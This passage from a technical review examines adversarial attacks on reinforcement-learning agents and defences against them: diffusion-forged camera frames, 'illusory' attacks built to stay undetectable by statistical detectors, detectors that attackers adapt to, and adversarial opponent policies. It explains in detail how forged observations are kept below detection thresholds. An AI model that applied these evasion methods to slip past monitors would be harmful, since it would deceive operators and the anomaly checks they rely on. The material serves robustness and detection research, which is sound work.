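| DMBP | 22.0 (35%) | 19.2 (44%) |

SHIFT-O cut the reward of one of the five defended policies by more than half, and SHIFT-I did so for two. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN lost less than half of their reward under every version of the attack. Although their smoothness penalties were designed to resist noise, these two policies also kept far more of their reward under SHIFT-O than the undefended policy did.

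Results from other environments support the claim well. In Pong, BankHeist, RoadRunner, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim, applying SHIFT-I to every frame cut every defended policy's reward by well over half. In AirSim, the defended scores fell from 40.3 to between 0.6 and 6.2. SHIFT-O was less effective there against DMBP, which kept about half its reward.

Another test compared gradient noise with SHIFT's false images on policies defended by DMBP. The Pong policy was trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns action probabilities directly. It scored 20.8 under noise of one brightness level, −12.3 under SHIFT-O and −20.0 under SHIFT-I. In a highway-driving task, the defended policy scored 22.5 without an attack, 16.8 under noise, 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

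### How much of the damage comes from realism?

SHIFT's attacker produces realistic frames and may also change a frame by any amount, so comparing it with noise limited to 15/255 cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. The transformed frames provide some evidence, since they also exceed that limit but look unrealistic, and DMBP repaired most of the damage they did. Realism therefore probably matters against a denoiser. A cleaner test would use false frames that look wrong but change as many pixels as SHIFT's do, and by as much.

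SHIFT's realism score is the same autoencoder error that the attack minimises, and the table for DP-DQN gives reason to doubt it. Sun and colleagues report no error for unaltered frames, but noise of one brightness level moves a frame by at most 0.33, so a genuine frame probably has an error near the 3.45 in the table's first row. SHIFT's frames score about 1. If so, forged frames score as more realistic than real ones, which suggests that the attack is tailored to this particular autoencoder. In a game, realism can be checked independently because the game program can draw any reachable state exactly. A researcher could search for the closest genuine frame to each forged one, or let the attacker choose only among genuine frames.

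The 25% attack rate reported for SHIFT-I also understates how often the victim sees false frames. Sun and colleagues ran both SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I on every frame and on the most important quarter of frames. Between attacks, SHIFT-O passes on the true frame, but SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames without the value guidance, because a true frame would expose the deception. The victim therefore receives no true frames once the attack has begun. In Freeway, SHIFT-I at the 25% rate left DP-DQN with a score of 7.4, compared with 10.6 when it attacked every frame, and it also did more damage to DMBP and the undefended DQN at the lower rate. Perhaps much of the harm comes from withholding true frames, and the guidance adds less than it seems to. Running SHIFT-I without guidance would settle this, but Sun and colleagues report no such run.

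SHIFT-O better shows the effect of occasional forgery. When it altered a quarter of the frames, DMBP still scored 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in Doom, where an unattacked DQN scores 75.4. In Pong, altering the same share of frames reduced DMBP's score to −9.8. A brief mistake matters more in Pong, where missing the ball immediately loses a point, than in Freeway, where a moment's hesitation has little effect.

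All these results depend on a worst-case attacker who controls the sensor feed and knows the true state. Such an attacker would be expected to defeat an agent that relies on one camera, and a good recording of an empty road might be enough. The experiments show that defences built for noise do not dependably protect against false frames that look clean, but they cannot show how often a less privileged attacker would succeed.

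### Replies and new attacks in 2026

Research on defences has mostly focused on bounded perturbations. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested each training method against 2,328 trained attackers per environment, whereas earlier work had used a few hundred at most. The attackers all used one of three families of perturbation attack on simulated robots, and none forged a realistic image. Testing against so many attackers helps to rule out apparent robustness due to a weak attacker, but only for perturbations within the bound.

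The closest thing to a reply comes from two of SHIFT's own authors. Venkatesh and colleagues examined the cautious decision rule behind DP-DQN. They state that diffusion attacks "sit outside this threat model", and their method shows why. The agent updates M, its set of possible true states, in two steps:

1. After observing a possibly false state, keep only those members of M that lie within the attacker's budget of the observation.
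2. After acting, replace each remaining member with the states that could follow from it.

If the attacker respects the budget, the true state always stays in M. A forged frame outside the budget can remove it at the first step, and from then on the agent reasons only about wrong states. A crude forgery might leave M empty, which would at least serve as a warning, but a consistent sequence of forged frames like SHIFT-I's need not. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly notes that when an agent plans with a learned model of the world, its internal state may differ from the physical state.

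The defender could widen the budget until it covers forgeries, but experiments by Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that this would greatly reduce performance when no attacker is present. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 5 × 5 cells to reach gold while avoiding a bomb. The attacker may report the agent's position as any adjacent cell, so every false observation is a valid state, as in a perfect forgery. When each agent faced attackers trained to beat it, the cautious agent averaged −435 and an ordinary agent averaged −612. With no attacker present, the ordinary agent scored 7 and the cautious agent scored −687. The cautious agent could rarely narrow the possibilities to fewer than three or four cells, and about 70% of its games ran to the limit of 1,000 steps because it would not risk approaching the goal.

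The rule worked well on a continuous version of the map, where the attacker could shift the reported position by only a quarter of a cell. The cautious agent scored about 2 under an attack that brought the ordinary agent down to −21, and it scored only slightly worse than the ordinary agent when there was no attack. Caution sacrifices little performance when the false state must be close to the true one, but a forged image can show a state that is far from it.

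Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, edit images with a diffusion model using only the target's accept-or-reject decisions. Unlike SHIFT, their method does not assume that the attacker can compute gradients through the victim's network. It attacks vision systems that make a single decision, and a policy would be harder to attack because each action changes the next frame.

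*STA* (2026) generates no images. It attacks driving policies that combine several sensors. The attack stores recent readings and delivers them in place of current ones, so the camera might show the road as it was a moment ago while another sensor's reading is current. Each reading is genuine and only the timing is false, so the doubts about SHIFT's realism score do not apply. Checking one sensor's frame by itself would not detect the attack, but a trustworthy timestamp on each reading would reveal the delay.

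## Tests of whether an attack can be detected from the observations

A false observation that looks ordinary can still contradict the ones before it. In CartPole, a simulated task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A frame showing the cart near the left edge looks ordinary, but it cannot come right after a frame showing the cart near the right edge, because no push moves the cart that far in one step. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, an early paper on this problem, argued that such inconsistencies make small-perturbation attacks trivial to detect, since the false observations do not fit the victim's own actions. A victim that detects an attack can stop or call for help, so a careful attacker has to avoid detection as well as do damage.

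### Two hypotheses about one sequence

Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence x of observations and actions when nobody attacks, and Q(x) its probability under attack. A detector reads one sequence and decides whether it came from P or Q. Its false-alarm rate α is the share of normal sequences it flags, and its miss rate β is the share of attacked sequences it does not flag.

By the Neyman-Pearson theorem, no test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks than one that raises the alarm whenever

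log( P(x) / Q(x) )

falls below a threshold. This quantity is a sum with one term per step, so many slightly unlikely steps can add up to strong evidence. A single step that the normal system never produces makes P(x) zero and settles the matter at once. A real defender seldom knows Q, so most practical detectors only measure how unusual a sequence is under P.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

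KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is the average of the log-ratio over normal sequences, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. It also limits every possible detector, however clever:

α · log( α / (1 − β) ) + (1 − α) · log( (1 − α) / β ) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

The left side is the divergence between the detector's verdicts with and without an attack. The bound holds because reducing a whole sequence to a verdict can lose information but never add any.

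At a false-alarm rate of 3% and a divergence of 0.11, measured with natural logarithms, no detector can catch more than about 18% of attacked episodes. Catching half would take a divergence of at least 0.56. Divergence adds up over independent episodes, so an attack may be easier to detect if the attacker repeats it. After ten episodes at 0.11 each, the maximum chance of detecting it rises to about 72%.

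### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turned this limit into a rule for the attacker. In the revised version published in 2024, an ε-illusory attack ν solves

minimise the victim's expected reward, subject to KL(P‖Q_ν) ≤ ε

where Q_ν is the distribution of what the victim observes and does under the attack. The rule says nothing about how far a false observation may be from the true one. It is also stricter than historical alignment, the condition that Sun and colleagues apply to forged images, which requires only that the next frame be possible. Here every sequence must also occur about as often as it normally would. To achieve this, the attacker has to know the true state and keep track of everything the victim has observed and done.

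If ε is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates are then one half, but strictly the bound gives β = 1 − α, where α is the false-alarm rate and β is the miss rate. A detector with a 3% false-alarm rate therefore catches 3% of the attacks.

Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example with a single step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks one of two actions, and the reward depends on both. An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state, so the victim always chooses wrongly, but the victim then observes A two thirds of the time. The divergence is (1/3)·log(1/2) + (2/3)·log 2 ≈ 0.23. Their paper reports about 0.11, which is closer to the 0.10 that base-10 logarithms give. A defender could record 30 episodes and raise an alarm if A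 appears 16 times or more. This rule has a false-alarm rate of about 2% and detects the attack 96% of the time.

The perfect illusory attacker reports B whenever the true state is A, and reports A in half of the cases where the true state is B. The victim then observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack, so it cannot detect the attack from any number of episodes. Two thirds of the reports are false. An undetectable attacker cannot falsify a larger share, because each false report of A must offset a hidden true A, and A occurs only a third of the time.

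If the right action earned 1 in both states and the wrong one 0, the victim's expected return would fall from 1 to 1/3. Franzmeyer and colleagues give 1/6, which would be a mistake with these equal rewards. Their figures are consistent if a wrong action earns nothing and the right action earns 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B. The expected return is then 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 without an attack and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 under the perfect attack.

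### Why a perfect attack needs randomness

The attacker in this example can avoid detection because the victim does not know in advance which state will occur. Suppose instead that the environment always starts in the same state s₀ and each next state is a fixed function f of the current state and action.

1. The victim normally observes s₀ at the start every time, so an undetectable attacker must show s₀.
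2. The victim takes some action a₀. The true state becomes f(s₀, a₀), which is also the only observation that ever follows s₀ and a₀ in normal operation, so the attacker must show it.
3. The same argument applies at every later step.

The attacker shows the true state throughout, so the attack has no effect. A perfect attack can therefore be effective only if the starting state or the dynamics have some randomness that the victim cannot check independently.

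However, randomness is not sufficient. In the earlier version of their paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues describe an environment with two possible starting states, where going up and then right succeeds from either. A victim that always does this ignores its observations, so false observations cannot hurt it.

The same version shows why checking one transition at a time can miss an attack. Suppose a system passes through B or C, then D, then E or F, with equal probability at each choice. Under attack, it always ends in E after B and in F after C. Each transition is as frequent as before, so only a detector that remembers the route taken before D could notice the difference. The full divergence is also hard to calculate, because each step depends on the whole history. *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Jain, 2024) extended the exact calculation to only two steps.

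### Experiments on four simulated systems

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright), and two simulated walking robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. The observations in these tasks are short lists of numbers, such as angles and speeds, not images.

The perfect attack needs no training. All four systems have symmetric starting positions, so a mirror-image start is as likely as the true one. The attacker first shows the victim the mirror image, then ignores the real system and shows what the victim's actions would have produced from that false start. In CartPole, the victim balances the pole it is shown while the real one falls. A recording of an earlier episode would not work nearly as well, because it would stop matching as soon as the victim acted differently.

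For ε-illusory attacks, the attacker was trained with reinforcement learning and penalised for detectable behaviour, with the penalty raised whenever the attack exceeded its limit. Detectability was measured by the average squared distance between the observation shown and the one that should have followed from the previous false observation. This measure replaced the divergence, which is infinite in a system with no random noise if the attacker always errs, because an observation that is off by any amount has probability zero. The replacement is reasonable if the detector's predictions have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, because the divergence per step is then the squared distance divided by 2σ². But it means that the attack is hidden only as long as the detector's model is imprecise, and a defender with an exact copy of the simulator could detect it.

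The detector, published by Haider and colleagues in 2023, learns from unattacked episodes how the system normally changes and gives each new transition an anomaly score. Franzmeyer and colleagues combined these scores over time using CUSUM, a standard rule for spotting a lasting change, and set the threshold so that 3% of normal episodes caused an alarm. They also adapted the attack to this detector by adjusting ε to its sensitivity in each environment, but they did not adapt the detector to the attack.

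The comparison attack was the learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. Both this attacker and the ε-illusory attacker could change each observation by up to 0.2, measured after scaling the readings by their largest absolute value. The perfect attack had no such limit. Each cell shows the share of episodes detected, followed by the victim's reward.

| System | Reward without attack | Learned attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
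|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | 100% / −1,387 | 3.6% / −980 | 3.0% / −1,205 |
| CartPole | 500 | 100% / 9 | 3.7% / 11 | 3.1% / 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | 100% / −1,644 | 0% / −241 | 2.9% / 6 |
| Hopper | 958 | 96% / −762 | 1.6% / −261 | 3.1% / 679 |

The detector went off about as often under the perfect attack as without an attack, as the theory requires. The attack did little harm in Hopper. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this may be because the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

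With a budget of 0.05, the detector caught the learned attack in 76% of Pendulum, 81% of CartPole and 87% of Hopper episodes. It still caught the attack in every HalfCheetah episode. "Trivially detected" is therefore fair for large perturbations but too strong for smaller ones.

The detection rates of zero for the ε-illusory attack in HalfCheetah are odd, because the detector flagged 3% of normal episodes. The attacked episodes apparently looked more normal than the genuine ones. A detector that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might be able to use this difference between the two distributions.

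To combine damage and detection, Franzmeyer and colleagues set the attacker's score to zero in every episode that the detector flagged. Before this adjustment, based on the rewards in the table, the ε-illusory attack did 76% as much damage as the learned attack, averaged across systems, and the perfect illusory attack did 64%. After the adjustment, the illusory attacks score 74% and 63% of the learned attack's original damage, and the learned attack itself scores about 1%.

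This adjustment favors the defender because it treats a detected attack as harmless no matter when the alarm sounds. In CartPole, the pole falls after only about nine steps under the learned attack, so an alarm on the eighth step would probably be too late to prevent the fall. The assumption is more reasonable for a slower system, or one that an attacker has to deceive for hours.

### Defences without an alarm

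Randomised smoothing and adversarial training gave little protection at the larger budget. On a scale where 100% is the most damaging attack, the learned attack scored 87% against an undefended victim, 72% against smoothing and 79% against adversarial training. At a budget of 0.05, smoothing lowered the attack's score from 85% to 50%, and adversarial training lowered it to 75%. Smoothing can also make the victim perform worse. Under a weak attack in CartPole, an undefended victim scored 485 points out of 500, while a smoothed victim scored only 180.

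The earlier version reports a score of 57% against the perfect attack with no defence, 53% with smoothing and 65% with adversarial training. Either defence has little to correct, because the victim already responds sensibly to the observations it gets, which are perfectly normal except that they are not connected to the real system.

A sensor that the attacker cannot alter can help the victim keep some of its performance. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this in CartPole by leaving either the pole readings or the cart readings untouched. With true pole readings, an ordinary victim scored 10, while one trained against an illusory attacker scored 182, still well short of the maximum of 500. With true cart readings, the two scores were 9 and 16. The victim therefore needs training to use the trustworthy sensor, and the sensor must measure something that matters for the task.

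Rewards could also serve as a trustworthy signal. In *ICML Rebuttal illusory attacks*, a document containing reviews of an early draft and the replies to them, a reviewer objects that a simple detector could watch for a change in the rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the victim calculates its reward from its own observations, so false observations also produce false rewards. This assumption fits a robot that judges its progress by camera, but it fits CartPole less well because the episode ends when the real pole falls. A victim informed of the ending would know that something had gone wrong with a pole it believed to be balanced, though only after the attack had succeeded.

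The same reviewer complained that the draft's detector judged each transition separately and kept no running total. The published version uses CUSUM and the detector by Haider and colleagues. At a budget of 0.2, the results barely changed. At 0.05, the new detector caught the learned attack less often in every system except HalfCheetah. The simple detector in the earlier version had caught it in at least 94% of episodes in all four systems. Another reviewer pointed out that earlier attacks had been tested on more complicated environments such as Atari games. That objection still stands, and an attacker may not be able to simulate a camera's view of a street as accurately as a cart and a pole.

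### Ten people watching videos

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the attacks. Ten graduate students watched an unaltered video of each of the two simpler systems, Pendulum and CartPole, followed by 18 Pendulum clips of 100 frames each and 24 CartPole clips of ten frames each. The students marked whether each clip showed the same system as the unaltered video. For the illusory clips, the researchers trained the attacker with an extra penalty on the largest error in any single reading, which should remove the most visible jumps.

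The participants marked 81% of the clips under the learned attack as different, and 83% of the CartPole clips under a simpler perturbation attack. They marked 32% of the illusory clips and 34% of the unaltered ones. The last two rates did not differ significantly at the 5% level, and the researchers concluded that people cannot detect illusory attacks from short sequences in these environments.

The conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because data that fail to reject equality may also be compatible with a sizeable difference. The published percentages correspond to 108 judgements of each kind, which is what nine participants would produce, not ten. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 14 percentage points fewer alarms on illusory clips to 11 points more, so the study could easily have missed a real ability to detect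 illusory clips. To have an 80% chance of finding a ten-point difference, it would have needed about 370 judgements of each kind. Judgements by the same person are not independent, and the printed standard deviations cannot be used to adjust for this because each is a third of its mean.

The participants were also poor at detecting attacks, since they flagged a third of the unaltered clips. Someone who operates a machine every day and watches it for longer than ten frames would probably do better. The study still supports the narrower claim that illusory attacks are much harder to notice than the older ones, because a gap of about 50 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

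### Newer detectors

Most work on detectors for learned policies has addressed faults and changed conditions rather than attackers. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built test environments whose dynamics change partway through use, and a detector that predicts the next observations with a recurrent network and monitors its prediction errors. *DEEDEE*, by Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), is much simpler, using only the average of each episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. It was about five percentage points more accurate on average than strong existing detectors and needed roughly 600 times less computation. Many kinds of anomaly evidently change very simple statistics. However, an attacker who knows which two statistics the detector uses only has to keep those two looking normal, so success with accidental faults is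 weak evidence of success against deliberate attacks.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a detector that fits two models and compares how well they support a transition and its reversal. It relies on the fact that many physical changes are much more plausible in one direction than in reverse, as when an unsupported pole falls. The paper covers corrupted observations, faulty actions and altered dynamics. It also warns that a learned model's errors tend to grow late in an episode, so a detector may raise the alarm even when the anomaly had no effect. A perfect illusory attack would also pass this test, since every transition it shows comes from the true dynamics and has the usual direction.

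Image detectors can also check for continuity. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that looks for disrupted trajectories in the apparent motion between frames. This should expose an object that vanishes between frames, but not a forged sequence in which everything moves smoothly.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

A detector's score on old attacks does not reliably predict how well it will work once attackers know about it. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini describes a bug in the evaluation code of a published defence for image classifiers. Changing one line of code reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. The case does not involve a policy, but it shows why a defence needs testing by someone who is trying to break it.

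Few detectors for policies have been tested in this way. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which studies an agent in a simulated power system, found that none of the attack papers it reviewed had checked whether their attacks were stealthy. Its own checks include testing whether the change from one observation to the next stays within the normal range and computing maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two collections of samples. In earlier studies the paper cites, this statistic detected simple gradient attacks but missed stronger ones that search for the smallest effective change.

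*Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a closer example of adaptation. The attacker interferes with a simulated vehicle's controls instead of its observations, and uses reinforcement learning to learn how to push the vehicle off course without being detected. The detector compares the vehicle's measured motion with a prediction and raises an alarm when the gap grows too large. It missed many attacks, which were brief and widely spaced. The vehicle's state estimator kept following the new trajectory correctly, so the measurements stayed close to the predictions even as the vehicle left its path.

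Wang and colleagues rebuilt the illusory attack in a weaker form as a baseline for their tests on DreamerV3, the agent with a learned world model. Their version keeps each altered frame close to a predicted clean frame and within a pixel budget, but it does not require whole sequences to occur with their normal frequencies. The printed formula also has the wrong sign, so following it literally would steer the victim towards better actions. The baseline's results are therefore weak evidence about illusory attacks as Franzmeyer and colleagues define them.

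All of these attackers have a good model of the victim's environment, which a real attacker might lack. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the conflict as a race between the attacker, who must learn the dynamics well enough to forge undetectable observations, and the victim, who must learn what is normal. The paper proves that its detector, which does not need an explicit model of the environment, learns at the best possible rate up to a constant factor and still works when attacks are intermittent. The victim can detect the mistakes of an attacker who starts forging too early, but cannot detect an attacker who has already learned the system perfectly.

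An attacker who acts in the world does not need to make the victim's observations consistent, because physics does so already. If another driver cuts across a car's path, a check for impossible motion will find nothing wrong. The manoeuvre might still be flagged by a detector that has learned how drivers usually behave, or by one that monitors the victim's internal activity, which Gleave and colleagues found to be unusual under attack. But either detector would have to distinguish a hostile driver from a lost or drunk one, and both kinds of driver produce real observations that are rare in training.

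## Experiments in simulated worlds where the attacker never edits the observation

A policy can fail on an unedited observation even when nobody is attacking it. In a simulator, researchers can search for such failures by choosing how an episode starts, or by training another agent to cause them. Because the simulator produces every observation, researchers don't need to set a perturbation budget or defend a realism score. The main difficulty is telling whether the policy was misled or faced a harder task.

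### Simple mazes that defeat a good agent

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, tested agents that move through computer-generated 3D mazes in first-person view to find a goal. On average, the agents do as well as people. The researchers then searched for maze layouts on which the agents did as badly as possible. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, explain that this search needs only the agent's rewards, not the gradients of its network.

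Randomly generated mazes almost never had a high failure rate, but the search found some that did. These mazes were not especially intricate, and the agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls, which should make a goal easier to find. Mazes that caused one agent to fail also caused others to fail, including some with very different network designs. The cause is therefore probably something the agents had in common, such as the kind of maze they trained on. The program that generated the training mazes may rarely produce one with most of its walls missing, so the views inside such a maze would be valid but rare in training.

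### Failures too rare for ordinary testing

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched only among starting conditions that the environment would produce by itself. One kind of agent drove a simulated car on a new track shape each episode and failed if it hit a wall. The other kind controlled a simulated human figure that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the figure fell.

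Random testing can easily miss such failures. If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failure in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. The median balancing agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training took, the chance of seeing no fall is still 6.5%. Over 50,000 episodes, it is 63%.

The numbers are worse for a real car. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. A car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that distance without a crash. The company would have to test the car for 300 million miles to reduce the chance of seeing no crash to 5%.

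Their alternative is to learn f(x), a prediction of how likely the agent is to fail from a starting condition x. A finished agent fails too seldom to provide enough examples, so they used its earlier, clumsier versions:

1. During the agent's training, record every starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a second network to predict failure from the starting condition and the stage.
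3. Draw many new starting conditions at random and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
4. Repeat step 3 with new draws until the agent fails.

The prediction may be far too high because it comes mostly from weaker agents, but it can still be useful. Suppose the true probability is g(x) · h, where g depends on the start x and h on the agent's skill. An error in h multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of the starts stays the same.

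The table gives medians over five agents of each kind.

| | Driving | Balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes until first failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes until first failure, chosen starts | 5 | 33 |
| Time needed, random starts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time needed, chosen starts | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for balancing. A simpler search reran the starts from which the agent had failed in training. It needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median balancing agent. For one agent it found none, because that agent had learned to handle all of those starts but could still fail from others.

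Even the chosen poses made the balancing agent fall only about once in 33 attempts. The agent's measured failure rate is correct for poses picked at random, but someone able to choose the pose could make the agent fall some 3,000 times as often.

A tester who chooses the starts has to correct for that choice when estimating the natural failure rate. Uesato and colleagues accept each random start x with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure from x, and weight its failures in proportion to 1/√f(x). Suppose one start in 1,000 is awkward and makes the agent fail 10% of the time, while the agent fails from the others once in a million. The awkward starts then make up 24% of the test runs instead of 0.1%, and each failure from one of them counts as 1/240 of a failure. The estimate is right on average even when f is inaccurate, as long as f is never zero where failures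 occur, although a poor f makes it noisier. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, this method needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for balancing, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for random testing.

The method assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions. If the agent developed a new weakness late in training, f would probably miss it. Uesato and colleagues also write that they never allow inputs from outside the agent's training distribution. This is only loosely true of the driving agents, since fewer than 20 of their training tracks could have come from the test distribution.

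Neither search fully distinguishes an agent's mistake from a starting position in which any agent would fail. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) addresses this problem in simulated football, where the victim is TiZero, a team of agents trained for 45 days. The search rates each match situation by regret, which is how much better a reference policy does against TiZero than TiZero does against itself from the same position. A hopeless position has low regret because the reference policy loses from it too.

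### Training an opponent against a fixed victim

A starting condition affects the victim only once, whereas an opponent can keep influencing it throughout the episode. Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents in four games between simulated robots:

- You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line.
- Kick and Defend: a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.
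- Sumo Humans: two human-shaped robots try to make each other fall.
- Sumo Ants: the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each robot observes the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints, all as numbers rather than images. The victims were 11 policies that another group had trained by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. These policies were the best available for the games.

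A two-player game is usually hard to learn because the opponent is learning too. Here the victim's policy π_v stays fixed, so the attacker faces a one-player problem. In the notation used earlier for this game, its transition rule is

T_adv(s′ | s, a_adv) = Σ over a_v of π_v(a_v | s) · T(s′ | s, a_adv, a_v)

The sum averages over the victim's possible actions in state s. The attacker cannot calculate it, even with perfect knowledge of the physics T, because it doesn't know π_v. But every step it plays against the victim is a sample from T_adv, which is enough to train the attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers later used the same reduction against Go programs.

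The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Gleave and colleagues trained it with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps, so the attacker had less than 3% as much training.

The attacker received no reward for confusing its victim, but in two of the games it learned a highly unusual strategy. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker falls to the ground at the start, lies in a contorted position and never gets up. The runner then falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of 1,000 games, while a normal blocker, which stands up and tries to obstruct the runner, won 47%. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper never stands up either.

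The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. If self-play had brought the runner and its normal opponent to an equilibrium, no blocker could have won more than 47% of games against that runner. The adversarial blocker won 86%, so self-play had stopped short of an equilibrium. The runner would lose at least 86% of games to its strongest possible opponent.

In Sumo Humans, a player who falls first loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of falling over. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponent did. Even the 88% figure needs some caution, because Gleave and colleagues count it as a loss when a player falls before its opponent has touched it, whereas the group that trained the victims counted it as a draw. The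 victims may have had less reason to learn to avoid such falls.

### Blinding the victim

A body on the ground could be an obstacle as well as a strange sight. To separate the two, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" copy of each victim that always receives a typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. The masked victim's body still moves in the same physical world, and the adversary is the same one as before. These are the opponents' win rates in You Shall Not Pass:

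| Opponent | Against the normal victim | Against the masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner won 99% of games once it could no longer observe the adversary. Against the normal blocker, the same blindness made the runner do worse, as it should have here too if the adversary won by getting in the way. The adversary therefore wins almost entirely through what the runner observes. The pattern is similar in the other games, though less clear.

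Masking serves the same purpose in this game as comparing altered and true frames does in pixel experiments, because it removes the adversary from the observation but leaves it in the world. It lets researchers compare one policy with and without one piece of information, whereas the football researchers compare two policies in the same situation.

The result is odd in terms of decision theory, where extra information never makes an ideal reasoner worse off on average. It also shows that these players can't be ranked in a single order of strength, because the normal runner does better than the masked one against a normal blocker but far worse against the adversary. Self-play methods tend to rely on such a ranking, since they use wins over earlier opponents as a sign of getting stronger.

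### Real observations, abnormal activity

The adversary's contortions are natural observations in the strict sense, but they are very unusual for the victim. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity of the 128 hidden units in a victim's policy network over 20,000 steps of play against a normal opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to this activity. The model describes typical activity as 20 overlapping bell-shaped clusters and gives the probability of any new pattern.

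The adversary produced the least probable activity of all the opponents tested, though an opponent that moved at random produced activity only slightly more probable. Normal opponents that the model had not been fitted to produced activity nearly as probable as the original opponent did, except in Sumo Humans, where it was as improbable as the activity produced by the random opponent. A detector based on this measure would have raised false alarms in Sumo Humans whenever a legitimate opponent played in an unfamiliar style.

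Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims fail on anything unfamiliar by playing them against two unoptimised opponents, the random one and a limp one that exerted no force. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, but between 30% and 50% of the time in Kick and Defend. Gleave and colleagues infer that most victims cope with unfamiliar observations unless an attacker chose those observations to mislead them.

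Two of the games provide only weak evidence for this. In Sumo Humans, a limp or flailing robot presumably falls over and loses by the rules before the victim's reaction matters, so its low win rate is weak evidence of how the victim handles strange observations. In Kick and Defend, a goalkeeper who does nothing wins whenever the kicker misses, and some of those misses might have happened against any goalkeeper. You Shall Not Pass is the cleanest test, since the blocker can lie still all game without losing and the runner only has to run past. The study has just one victim policy for that game. Against that runner, the adversary wins 86% of games and the random opponent wins less than 1%, even though they cause similarly improbable activity.

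Masking supports the same conclusion. The masked runner observes a blocker that stays at its starting position while the runner moves down the track. Although these observations are unlike those in a normal game, the runner still beats the adversary almost every time.

Unfamiliarity seems to make the attack possible more than it causes the victim to fail. Training has done little to correct the victim's reactions to contorted bodies, so some of these reactions are disastrous. A random contortion rarely triggers one at the right moment, but the adversary has millions of steps to find contortions that do. In much the same way, noise added to an Atari frame does more harm when it is optimised than when it is random.

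The result also complicates the claim that such observations lie on the data manifold. They do if the manifold includes everything the game's physics can produce, but the activity measurements suggest that they lie well outside a manifold limited to what the victim commonly saw in training. The second definition is the relevant one for a denoiser or anomaly detector, because both learn from recorded play.

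### Fine-tuning against the adversary

Gleave and colleagues tried defending the runner in You Shall Not Pass by continuing its training against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate from about 87% to about 10%. However, a runner that continued training against only the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. When each training game instead used either the adversary or a normal blocker at random, the runner kept most of that skill, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

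The researchers then froze each retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, but the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it.

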